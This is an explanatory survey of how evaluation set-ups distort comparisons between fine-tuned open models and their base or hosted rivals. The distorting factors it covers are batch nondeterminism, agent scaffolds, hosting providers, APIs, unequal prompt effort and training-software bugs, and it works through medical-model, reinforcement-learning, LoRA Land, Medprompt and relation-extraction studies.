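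*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes differences in a model's calculations for the same request mainly to changes in batch size. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and its size depends on how busy the server is. The customer can't see or control the batch. When it is small, the software may split a long sum among more processor cores to keep them all working, which changes the order of the additions and can slightly change the result. The paper rejects the common explanation that the differences come from the order in which a chip's parallel calculations happen to finish, because the calculations in a typical language model give the same result every time if the server handles exactly the same group of requests.

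Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the company changed the software to do its calculations in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds.

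Different wording can change a score, though it doesn't always. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups when the software calculated in a common 16-bit number format, and zero in a 32-bit format. On the 500 MATH problems, the standard deviation in the 16-bit format was about 1 point. They recommend either averaging several runs at a higher temperature or using 32-bit calculations for a single run at temperature zero. Users of a hosted model can only do the first, because the provider chooses the number format.

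### Agents and their scaffolds

Small differences can grow more when a model works as an agent, because each action affects its next input. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the base model Qwen3-32B worked twice on the same task at temperature zero. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run solved the task.

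They collected 60,000 such attempts on SWE-bench Verified, using three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the set-up. They calculate that, with typical variation, researchers need about nine runs per model to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points won't hold for every benchmark, so researchers need to measure the variation in their own tests. In *AgentLens* (2026), another test of coding agents, five runs of one model gave overall scores with a standard deviation of less than 1 point on a 100-point scale, but the model passed 16 of the 32 individual tests in some runs and failed them in others.

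The developers of DeepSWE-Preview had fine-tuned it from Qwen3-32B for programming, using a scaffold called R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues' results for the two models show how much the verdict on fine-tuning can depend on the settings:

| Scaffold | Temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-Preview | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | As each developer recommends | 23.9% | 34.4% | +10.5 points |
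| R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.2% | −3.1 points |
| nano-agent | 0 | 16.4% | 20.4% | +4.0 points |

Each figure is an average of ten runs, so run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain the reversal on R2E-Gym. Using temperature zero for both models, even though it looks fair, hid a gain that users following the developers' advice would have seen.

Changing the scaffold can affect scores even more. Devstral-2, another open-weight coding model, solved 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on the same benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the largest influence on agent benchmark scores.

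A model's score on SWE-bench Verified depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that some models often failed tasks because they called the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold incorrectly. Developers train their models to work with some scaffolds more than others. The open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. The proprietary Claude 3.7 Sonnet also rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold.

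A provider's published score may therefore reflect both its model and a scaffold that customers don't have. Such a score is a poor baseline for comparing the models themselves, unless the fine-tuned model ran in the same scaffold. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find the limits of what current systems can do.

An organisation's scores can stop being comparable with its own earlier ones when it changes its test setup. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its main chart now shows only results from the new version. Developers have also left out tasks that would not run on their computers. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These omissions probably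 have little effect on scores, since leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Memory and computing power

The memory and processing power available to an agent can also change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has a recommended amount of each for every task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

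Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. Failures caused by the computing set-up fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that amount, these failures fell by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On a statistics task, for example, some models first installed several large software packages, which exceeded the strict limit before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

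Applying the same resource limit to two models can thus favour one of them. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and match.

### Different hosts for the same open weights

Researchers who lack the hardware for a large open-weight model often pay a hosting company to run it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports a test in which the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 32 times on AIME 2025 through each host, with reasoning effort set to high. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 86.7% at Groq, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models.

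Azure's low score came from old software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium. Microsoft fixed the fault, and within days Azure's score was also 93.3%. Anyone who tested the model on Azure at high effort before the fix would have unknowingly recorded a medium-effort score. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running the same model and still found a gap of 12.5 points on AIME 2025, mainly because some services ran faster versions that used 8-bit numbers.

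Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or rejected requests because of heavy traffic. At Amazon, the reasoning-effort setting again failed to reach gpt-oss-120b, this time when requests came through the gateway OpenRouter. Hosting problems affected GLM-4.6, then a new model, more than the established Qwen3. Unlike in its normal scoring, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after retries, so some of these gaps reflect unreliable service rather than worse answers.

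These faults mostly lower scores, so testing an open model through a third party can understate its ability. This could make a proprietary model look better than its open rival. It could also exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning, if researchers run their fine-tuned model carefully on their own computers but test the base model through a faulty host. But a host that differs from the original set-up isn't necessarily worse. *DiFR* (2025) measured how closely several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B matched a reference version, and notes that a mismatch can come from a harmless choice such as a different chat template. Epoch AI suggests using the developer's own service as a reference, where one exists.

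### Different interfaces to the same model

The API used to send requests can also affect a model's answers. MiniMax (2025), which developed the open-weight model M2, found that many users were unknowingly getting worse performance from it. M2 reasons between tool calls and relies on that reasoning in later steps, but the widely used Chat Completions API, which OpenAI introduced and many other companies copied, had no way to send the reasoning back to the model with the next request.

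On Tau², a test of agents that deal with customers, M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning in the input and 64 without it. Epoch AI cites this 23-point gap as a difference between interfaces. Leaving out the reasoning lowered the score by 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, but by only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax has since added a field for the reasoning to its own version of the interface, but the user's software still has to send the reasoning back.

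Proprietary models have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface, and Anthropic supports only some of Claude's features through its version of Chat Completions. Researchers who want to test many models with one program tend to choose Chat Completions because nearly every provider supports it. They may then get a lower score for a proprietary model than its provider published, and a fine-tuned model could beat that lower score without beating the proprietary model as its provider runs it.

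## Studies that gave the original model the same care as the fine-tuned one

Researchers who compare a fine-tuned open-weight model with its own base model can keep copies of both and run them on the same computers with the same software. This eliminates version drift and differences between hosts, so these comparisons are a good way to measure the effect of putting more work into one model's prompt or training than into the other's.

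### Medical models and their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment. It compared seven medical language models, and two medical vision-language models that also take images, with the general models they were built from. Most of the developers had used continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further on a large body of text, here mainly research articles from the PubMed database. The tests were 13 sets of text questions and eight sets of image questions, all with fixed answer choices.

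For each pair of models and each test, the procedure was as follows:

1. Generate ten prompt formats at random, using the method of Sclar and colleagues, and add one standard format. Draw ten sets of three worked examples from the training questions.
2. Run one model with all 110 combinations of format and examples on up to 500 validation questions, which are separate from the test questions. Keep the combination with the highest accuracy. For tests without worked examples, only the 11 formats need comparing.
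3. Do the same for the other model, so that each has its own best prompt.
4. Run both models on the test questions and calculate the difference in accuracy.
5. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test questions, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference again. Do this 10,000 times.
6. Record a win or a loss for the medical model only if the middle 95% of those differences lies entirely above or entirely below zero. Otherwise, record a tie.

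Steps 4 to 6 are a paired comparison that uses resampling instead of a formula.

Without worked examples, the medical language models won 9.4% of the comparisons and lost 34.3%. With three examples, they won 12.1% and lost 38.2%. Jeong and colleagues then repeated the analysis using a method they considered common in the field. They chose the prompt for the medical model only, gave it to both models, and counted whichever scored higher as the winner. With the same weights and test questions, the medical language models now won 70.5% of the comparisons without worked examples. For the vision-language models, the share of wins rose from 6.3% to 62.5%.

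This contrast combines two changes, the one-sided prompt and the missing significance test. The table separates them for the seven language models, tested without worked examples. In the first row the models wrote their answers freely, and in the second the software restricted them to the answer letters. Several figures are averages of the individual models' rates.

| Form of answer | Own prompt for each model, with the test | Medical model's prompt for both, with the test | Medical model's prompt for both, without the test |
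|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 9.4% won, 34.3% lost | 37.2% won, 14.1% lost (six models) | 70.5% won, 29.5% lost |
| Letter only | 16.9% won, 14.5% lost | 33.3% won, 5.5% lost | 68.0% won, 32.0% lost |

In the second row, giving both models the medical model's prompt doubled the medical model's wins and cut its losses by more than half. Dropping the test doubled the wins again, but it also raised the losses from 5.5% to 32.0%, because every tie became a win or a loss. Without ties, two equally good models would each win about half of the comparisons, so 70.5% is less impressive than it looks. The margin of wins over losses was 2 percentage points with separate prompts, 28 with the shared prompt and 36 without the test. Most of the bias towards the medical models therefore came from the prompt, while dropping the test mainly meant that chance differences were counted as wins or losses.

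Some results reversed when the prompts changed. When both models used OpenBioLLM-8B's prompt, OpenBioLLM-8B beat its base model on nine of the 13 text tests and lost on none. When each model used its own prompt, OpenBioLLM-8B won on none and lost on seven. These counts include only statistically significant differences.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, shows how small the difference between two prompts can be. On one test, the best prompt for the model Clinical-Camel put the word "Question" between double asterisks, followed by an equals sign. The best prompt for its base model put three hash signs before the word and a colon after it. Both prompts gave the same instruction, though their worked examples could differ. With three examples, Clinical-Camel beat its base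 model on six of 11 tests when both used Clinical-Camel's prompt, but on none when each used its own.

The extended version also shows the effect of the significance test. With separate prompts, the vision-language model LLaVA-Med won one of eight image tests when wins had to be statistically significant, and five when they did not. Five of the eight image tests have only 25 questions each, so a single answer changes the score by 4 points.

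Six of the nine original reports on these medical models compared them with their base models, but none tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

The experiment shows more convincingly that medical training rarely helped than that it did harm. When the models answered in free text, the harness marked an answer wrong if it was ambiguous or did not match exactly. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 92.3% of its comparisons with three worked examples under this rule, but only 23.1% when it had to choose a letter, so much of its deficit probably came from failing to answer in the required form.

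The prompt search was also rougher than the number 110 suggests, because nine of the 13 text tests had only 11 to 33 validation questions, too few to tell good prompts apart reliably. This affected both models in a pair. For BioMistral-7B, Jeong and colleagues kept the format its developers recommended and searched only for the best examples, so they tried fewer prompts for it than for its base model. It was still the only medical language model to win more often than it lost both with and without worked examples.

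Other comparisons support this. Dada, Koraş and colleagues, in *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, compared 12 biomedical models with their base models on six clinical tasks, and 11 did worse. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) reports a much larger gap for one small model. On cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%. But OpenBioLLM-8B was built from the plain Llama-3-8B, so that gap includes the effect of Meta's own instruction training. The 70-billion-parameter version was built from the Instruct model, and on another set of cases it scored 66.4%, compared with 65% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

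### Results after both models had further fine-tuning

The 2024 experiment used closed questions, models from 2023 and 2024, and mostly continued pretraining, so it provides little evidence about models fine-tuned on worked examples of the task itself, such as Phind's coding models.

Jeong and colleagues addressed part of this gap. They increased the number of medical language models to ten, added eight tests based on clinical notes, and fine-tuned both models of each pair on the training questions for a test. For every language model, they chose from the same 15 combinations of training settings. On the tests of medical knowledge, the medical models won 53.8% of the comparisons and tied the rest, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties.

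BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost to its base model on nearly every test when both were only prompted, but beat it on three of four knowledge tests after both were fine-tuned. Training on medical text had apparently taught it something that didn't show up with prompting alone. Giving two models the same care can therefore mean prompting them the same way or, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, training them the same way, and the two approaches can favour different models.

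The clinical notes produced the opposite pattern. With prompts alone, Clinical-Camel and Med42-v1-70B beat their shared base model, Llama-2-70B, on seven and six of the eight tests respectively, and lost on none. After all three models were fine-tuned, the two medical models tied with the base model on all eight. Llama-2-70B had no instruction training, while the data for the medical models included conversations and exam questions. Their early lead probably came from learning to answer in the expected way, which the base model also learned from fine-tuning.

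A low score for a model without instruction training is hard to interpret. *Position* (2025) points out that such a model learns to continue a text plausibly, and that a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation. The model may write "C" and then explain why C is a common mistake, but software that reads only the first letter marks the answer wrong. Fine-tuning can raise the score just by making the model put its final answer where the software reads it.

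### Low baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

The same problem appears in research on mathematical reasoning. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an online analysis of seven widely shared papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models. Some reported gains from a single training example, or from rewards unrelated to correct answers. For each paper, Chandak and colleagues compared the reported score of the model before training with its score in the developer's official release or in the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

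Chandak and colleagues found that most of the papers had scored the starting model well below its results in the reference tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those tests. The researchers suspected causes including the wrong prompt format, poor answer extraction, unsuitable temperatures, different length limits and the absence of worked examples.

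One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, shows how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and gave the model's starting score on the 500 MATH problems as 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. The last column of the table shows each gain relative to the higher figure.

| Reward during training | Gain claimed over 49% | Score after training | Lead over 64.3% |
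|---|---|---|---|
| For correct answers | 28.8 points | about 78% | about 14 points |
| For agreeing with the model's own majority vote | 26.5 points | about 76% | about 11 points |
| For incorrect answers | 24.6 points | about 74% | about 9 points |
| For correct answers, with a single training problem | 24.4 points | about 73% | about 9 points |
| At random | 21.4 points | about 70% | about 6 points |
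| For the right answer format only | 16.4 points | about 65% | about 1 point |

If 64.3% is the right baseline, training with a reward for format alone raised the score almost no more than a better test set-up would have without training. Training with random rewards still raised the score, but by 6 points instead of 21.

The last column has a weakness, however, because Chandak and colleagues did not test the trained models again, so they too were comparing copied scores from different set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the scores after training. If it had added 15 points to the scores both before and after training, the original gains would stand. The true gains probably lie between the two columns, since a model that has already learned the expected format benefits less from a better prompt. Testing both models under one set-up would settle this, and Chandak and colleagues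 asked authors to release their trained weights and individual answers so that others could run those tests.

The 64.3% baseline is also debatable. Qwen's own report gives the model 55.4% with four worked examples, but that score is for the full MATH test, so it is not directly comparable. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) measured 68.5% on the 500 problems, averaged over 16 runs without a chat template. When shown only the first 60% of each problem, the model still gave the right answer 45.5% of the time. It had probably seen many of the problems in training, in which case none of these scores measures reasoning alone.

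Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not fully fair to compare a trained model tested without worked examples to the original model tested with them, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no further training. This is a reasonable demand for a claim about reasoning ability, though a user who wants a model that works with a plain prompt may still value the training. Their analysis shows that the papers had not established how large their gains were, but it does not show that the gains were zero. When Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested other models under the same set-up, many gains shrank and a few held up.

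### Software bugs that weakened the baseline

A baseline can also be weak because something went wrong in its training. Developers usually train reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Newer mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage, and their developers reported better results than the standard sequence. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this lead to two bugs in the software that trained the baselines.

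The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into parts, calculates an adjustment to the weights from each part, and applies the sum of these adjustments. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the adjustment from the first part of each batch.

The other bug affected how some training programs averaged the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text. If one part of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the average over all tokens is 1.1. The faulty programs would average the two averages and get 1.5, which gives the tokens in the shorter part too much weight.

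To measure the damage, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same worked solutions with and without each bug, three times per version:

| Version of the training software | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both bugs fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate training program without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

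The last row is a useful check on the repaired program, because an independently written program gave almost the same score. The mixed-policy methods had used that independent program, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the baselines they were compared with. This could have happened without the researchers intending to favour their own methods. Using the same prompt, sampling settings and harness for every model would not have exposed the bug, because it had already affected the baseline's weights.

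SRFT, one of the mixed-policy methods, had a weak baseline because its developers trained the baseline with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times lower than other groups used, and with batches twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that training, the baseline averaged 48.3. With the other groups' settings, it averaged 53.8, which reduced SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1.

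They then ran the whole standard sequence with correct software, and it averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, it averaged 43.7, against 21.5 for the best competing method. SRFT scored higher on three tests outside mathematics, averaging 62.5 against 59.9.

The 3.8-point lead over SRFT is weaker evidence than the measurements of the bugs, because SRFT's score of 53.2 is copied. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five rivals, once each. One of them, LUFFY, averaged 46.3 in their run, while its developers had reported 50.1. That difference is as large as the lead over SRFT, although a similar drop in SRFT's score would widen the lead. For two of the methods, Limozin and colleagues had to assume that the baselines came from the affected software, because the developers had published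 too little detail. They also leave open whether a mixed-policy stage would help a model after proper supervised fine-tuning.

### How far this applies to hosted baselines

Anyone with the hardware could have downloaded the medical models and their base models and checked the comparisons. In the reinforcement-learning papers, the starting models were public even where the trained ones were not, and anyone could inspect the faulty training software. The papers were still published with these problems. The DeepSpeed bug entered the code in September 2024, and Limozin and colleagues published their findings in April 2026. Unequal care can distort a comparison even when both sets of weights are public, so researchers who use a hosted baseline cannot assume they have avoided the problem. They also have fewer ways to look for it, because they can try other prompts through the API but cannot inspect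 or repeat the training.

Searching for a good prompt on a hosted model is affordable for short answers. Trying 110 combinations on 500 questions takes 55,000 requests. At 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens of output, this would cost about $275 per test, plus input. For an agent that writes a million tokens per task, the same search would cost more than half a million dollars.

The bias found in the medical study may not be as large in comparisons with hosted models. The study reports shares of comparisons won, not points of accuracy, and the models in each pair were often so close that a small change in the prompt could reverse the result. Reversing a hosted model's lead of 15 points would take a much larger effect. Several of the base models also had no instruction training and lost points when an unfamiliar prompt led them to answer in the wrong format. Companies train their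 hosted models extensively to follow instructions, so those models probably lose fewer points this way.

The direction of the bias can differ too. Researchers who re-run a hosted model with a prompt developed for their own model repeat the one-sided condition in the medical study, and the hosted model's score is likely to be too low. If they instead copy a score from the provider's report, the hosted model may have had the extra care, and the comparison may understate the fine-tuned model.

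## Direct tests of fine-tuned open models against hosted models

Researchers who run the hosted model themselves instead of copying published scores still have to decide how much work to put into the prompt and how many examples of the task to include in it.

### LoRA Land and its scores for GPT-4

One of the largest tests of this kind came from Predibase, a company that makes software for fine-tuning and running models. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ten open-weight models, with 2.5 to 8.5 billion weights, separately on each of 31 tasks, which gave 310 models. The tasks included sorting news by topic, picking out names, writing headlines, school mathematics and programming. Every training run used LoRA with the same settings and fitted on a single graphics processor.

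The hosted baseline was the snapshot gpt-4-0613. To limit costs, Zhao and colleagues used at most the first 1,000 test items of each task. One task, writing database queries, had 15,878 items, and running GPT-4 on all of them would have cost about $400. All models got a short instruction with one worked example or none.

Of the 310 fine-tuned models, 224 scored higher than GPT-4 on their task. The paper's summary gives an average lead of 10 points, but that figure compares GPT-4's average of 66.1 with an average of 75.6 for the best of the ten fine-tuned models on each task. A user doesn't know in advance which of the ten will do best, and the winner's score is probably partly luck because the same test items were used to choose it. The average lead across all 310 models was 2.7 points. Zephyr-7b, the strongest base model overall, averaged 74.2 after fine-tuning, 8.1 points above GPT-4.

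The count of 224 also includes very small leads. On nine of the 31 tasks, GPT-4 and the best fine-tuned model were within 3 points of each other. With 1,000 items and scores near 85%, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 1.6 points if they are treated as independent. A lead such as the 0.8 points on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, could therefore easily be due to chance.

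GPT-4's own scores are a bigger concern. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, ran the same snapshot on several of the same benchmarks, usually with more worked examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-4, Predibase's test | GPT-4, second test | Worked examples in the second test | Predibase's best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.3% | 92.1% | 8, with written reasoning | 56.9% |
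| DROP (reading) | 39.3% | 74.4% | 3 | 74.1% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 80.5% | 91.9% | 1 | 83.4% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 83.2% | 87.1% | 1 | 84.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.4% | 81.3% | 5 | 58.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.9% | 66.4% | None | 43.3% |

The best fine-tuned model on GSM8K leads GPT-4 by about 20 points in Predibase's test but trails the other GPT-4 score by 35. OpenAI had published a figure almost identical to that higher score, 92.0%, also using worked examples and written reasoning. Using the other GPT-4 scores also changes the winner on HellaSwag and WinoGrande and eliminates the lead on DROP. The comparisons are rough because the two groups may have used different items and measured word overlap on DROP differently. But such differences could not explain the 55-point gap between the two GPT-4 scores on GSM8K.

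On HumanEval, Predibase's score for GPT-4 was well above both 66.4% and OpenAI's published 67.0%, so a plain prompt doesn't always lower a hosted model's score. Since the snapshot was the same, the difference probably came from the set-up. Set-up differences could also explain the gap between GPT-4's scores in the 2023 HumanEval claims.

GPT-4's 37.3% on GSM8K has two likely explanations. GPT-4 may have answered without working through the problems, or it may have reached the right number but written it in a form that the marking software missed, since the software used a fixed search pattern to find the final number. GSM8K's own solutions all end in the same layout, which a fine-tuned model learns to copy.

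Zhao and colleagues deliberately used plain prompts. Companies often showcase their models using elaborate prompts designed for a single benchmark, which makes the scores hard to compare, and hand-picked examples can favour one model. Short prompts are also easier to reproduce. The researchers wrote every prompt as a text to be completed, so that base models without instruction training could handle it.

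This is a good reason for comparing the ten base models with each other or with their fine-tuned versions, but a weaker one for the comparison with GPT-4. The fine-tuned models had already learned the task from hundreds or thousands of examples, so a bare instruction put them at little disadvantage. GPT-4 had no examples to indicate how long its answer should be or whether to show its working. Anyone who can fine-tune a model on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems can also put eight of them in GPT-4's prompt. The 37.3% is therefore best read as GPT-4's score when the user gives it no examples. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of more advanced prompting among their limitations.

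### How overlap scoring rewards the expected format

Zhao and colleagues marked 12 of the 31 tasks with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. It looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual form of the score is

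ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n)

Suppose the reference headline is "Central bank raises interest rates again". A model that writes "Central bank raises rates again" shares five words with it in order and scores 10/11, or 0.91. A model that writes "Borrowing will cost more after the central bank tightened its policy" reports the same event but shares only two words in order, so it scores 4/17, or 0.24. Extra words also lower the score, so a correct 12-word sentence that contains a one-word reference answer scores only 2/13, or 0.15.

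Fine-tuning on thousands of headlines from one newsletter teaches a model their usual length and phrasing, which raises its score even if its comprehension of the news does not improve. In Predibase's results, the best fine-tuned models led GPT-4 by an average of 19 points on the 12 tasks with overlap scoring and 3.6 points on the other 19 tasks. If GPT-4's GSM8K score had been 92.1%, the average lead on those 19 tasks would have been 0.7 points.

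The most extreme case is a task in which models list the topics of Reuters news articles. GPT-4 scored 1.4%, GPT-3.5 scored 2.6%, and no open model scored above 1.0% before fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model scored 47.9%. The models without fine-tuning probably didn't know which topic names the reference answers used or how to write them, since GPT-4 could probably tell what the articles were about.

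Overlap scoring can also be too generous. Two database queries that differ in a single number share nearly all their words but may return different records. GPT-4's 1.1-point lead over the best fine-tuned model on the query task is therefore weak evidence that more of its queries worked. Zhao and colleagues used ROUGE-L for this task because they had trouble integrating the benchmark's own scoring software.

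A user may still care about format, for example if another program has to read the output. The fine-tuned model's advantage is then real, although a few examples in the prompt might give a hosted model much of the same benefit.

### Medprompt against Med-PaLM 2

More work on the prompt can also move a general model ahead of a specialised one. In 2023 the best published results on several medical exam benchmarks belonged to Med-PaLM 2, a proprietary model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, a study led by Microsoft, tried to beat it with GPT-4 and no fine-tuning. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

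1. Convert each question in the benchmark's training set into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Ask GPT-4 to reason through each training question and answer it. Keep the reasoning only if the answer is correct.
3. For each test question, find the five training questions closest in meaning. Put them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning and answers.
4. Ask GPT-4 the test question five times, and shuffle the answer options each time.
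5. Take the most frequent answer.

The table shows five of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4, five fixed examples | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 with Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 81.4% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 72.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 86.4% | 88.7% | 95.8% |
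| MMLU, professional medicine | 93.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Med-PaLM 2 beat GPT-4 on seven of the nine benchmarks when GPT-4 was given an ordinary five-example prompt. With Medprompt, GPT-4 led on eight and tied on the ninth. Of Medprompt's steps, written reasoning added the most on MedQA, about 3.4 points, although Nori and colleagues note that each step's contribution depends on the order in which they added the steps. Reasoning examples written by GPT-4 also worked better in the prompt than those clinical experts wrote for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%).

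Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark until they had finished designing their method, to check that they had not fitted it to the questions they worked with. GPT-4 did about as well on the set-aside questions (91.3% on average) as on the rest (90.6%).

Nori and colleagues copied Med-PaLM 2's scores from Google's papers. Each score was the best result from several prompting strategies that Google had tried on that benchmark, one of which called the model 44 times per question. GPT-4 used a single strategy throughout, Medprompt, which called the model five times per question. These differences probably helped Med-PaLM 2, which makes GPT-4's lead on MedQA more convincing. That lead is 3.7 points on 1,273 questions, or about 2.9 standard errors. On PubMedQA, GPT-4's lead of 0.2 points is a single question out of 500.

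Nori and colleagues did not run Med-PaLM 2 with Medprompt, so the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning on medicine would still help a model with an equally good prompt. Contamination could also explain the result. In earlier work they found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the questions, but they acknowledge that their test could not rule this out. They also don't identify the GPT-4 snapshot in the main text.

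Both GPT-4 with Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 had help from labelled examples. Medprompt did not change GPT-4's weights, but it searches a whole training set of questions with known answers for examples to put in the prompt. Google had fine-tuned Med-PaLM 2 on parts of the same benchmarks. People sometimes describe the result as a victory for prompting without training data, but both methods used such data.

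### Relation extraction in 2026

Newer studies have compared fine-tuned open models with much stronger hosted ones. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them, such as "born in" or "employed by", from a fixed list. They fine-tuned five open-weight models with 360 million to 3 billion weights on up to 200,000 labelled examples per run.

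Christou and Tsoumakas gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short instruction and the list of allowed labels, but no worked examples. They wrote no special prompt for either model. They accessed both through the OpenRouter gateway and left reasoning effort at the default, which for GPT-5.4 meant no reasoning.

Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

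| Model | Average F1, seven general benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned, two examples in the prompt | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned, two examples in the prompt | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa-base, an older type of model, trained on each benchmark | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned, no examples in the prompt | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.662 |

The fine-tuned Llama model beat both hosted models on all seven benchmarks even without examples in its prompt, so the two examples in some of the small models' prompts do not explain the lead. RoBERTa-base also scored high, although it has only 125 million weights and picks a label instead of writing text. This suggests that the labelled data mattered far more than the choice of model. Christou and Tsoumakas draw the same conclusion and say that their result does not mean that small models are "intrinsically stronger".

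The average gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test items. The effect of variation between training runs is less certain, because Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once, and another run could change the order of the closest models. On one benchmark, a hosted model had seemed to do better in an earlier test on a sample of the items, but the fine-tuned models scored higher when all the models were tested on the full set.

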